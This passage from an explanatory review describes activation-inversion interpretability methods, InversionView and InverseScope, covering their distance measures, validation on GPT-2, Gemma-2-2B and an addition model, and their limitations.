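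Much of the difference between the Euclidean and cosine limits follows from how the two distances are defined. For activations of equal length, a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a normalised Euclidean distance of about 0.45, so the two limits that gave similar results were almost equivalent. Huang and colleagues suspect instead that Euclidean distance needs a looser limit because GPT-2's activations have 768 dimensions, compared with 32 and 64 in the smaller models. As in Oz and colleagues' image inversions, direction and distance give similar results once something else keeps the inputs realistic.

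The method's readings agreed with an earlier, much more laborious analysis for 23 of the 26 GPT-2 components that the analysis had identified. For the addition model, Huang and colleagues could check all 810,000 possible inputs. For the eight targets they examined, the decoder was reasonably likely to write all of the inputs close to each target.

The main limitation is that the method cannot reveal information about anything that all the candidate inputs share. The decoder for the GPT-2 task was trained only on sentences about two people and a gift, so a component that seemed to hold almost no information may simply detect that kind of sentence.

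#### Scaling up

*InverseScope* extends the approach to models with up to 7 billion parameters and uses a more efficient decoder. On the gift task, 3.5 per cent of the inputs it generated fell outside the accepted distance, compared with 10.2 per cent for *InversionView*.

Luo and colleagues train the decoder on activations with added noise. They use cosine distance, which places no limit on how much the noise may lengthen an activation, so they also keep the length within 10 per cent of the original.

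They also measure whether a feature is preserved, rather than judging by eye. The researcher proposes a feature, such as the name of the person who receives the gift, and counts how often the sampled inputs share its value with the original. They applied this to Gemma-2-2B, using prompts with three examples of a translation followed by a new word. The outputs of the attention layers began to carry the kind of translation at around layer 13, and the new word only from layer 16. This could explain an earlier finding that only a few middle layers hold an abstract representation of the task. So far, the method works reliably only on inputs of a few dozen tokens.

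Neither method assumes that concepts are directions, so neither can confirm that they are. If all the sampled strings have a count of three, the activation must contain the count, but it could encode the count along a line, around a circle or in some other way. Both methods also depend on a measure of closeness that treats every dimension equally, which Huang and colleagues acknowledge may not be the best choice.

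For images, one could sample candidates from a generative model and check them with the network under study. Much of the detail would still come from the generator, but that detail should vary between samples, while the detail determined by the activation should stay the same. Mahendran and Vedaldi's five reconstructions of one photograph were an early version of this, but their prior was too weak to make the samples look natural.
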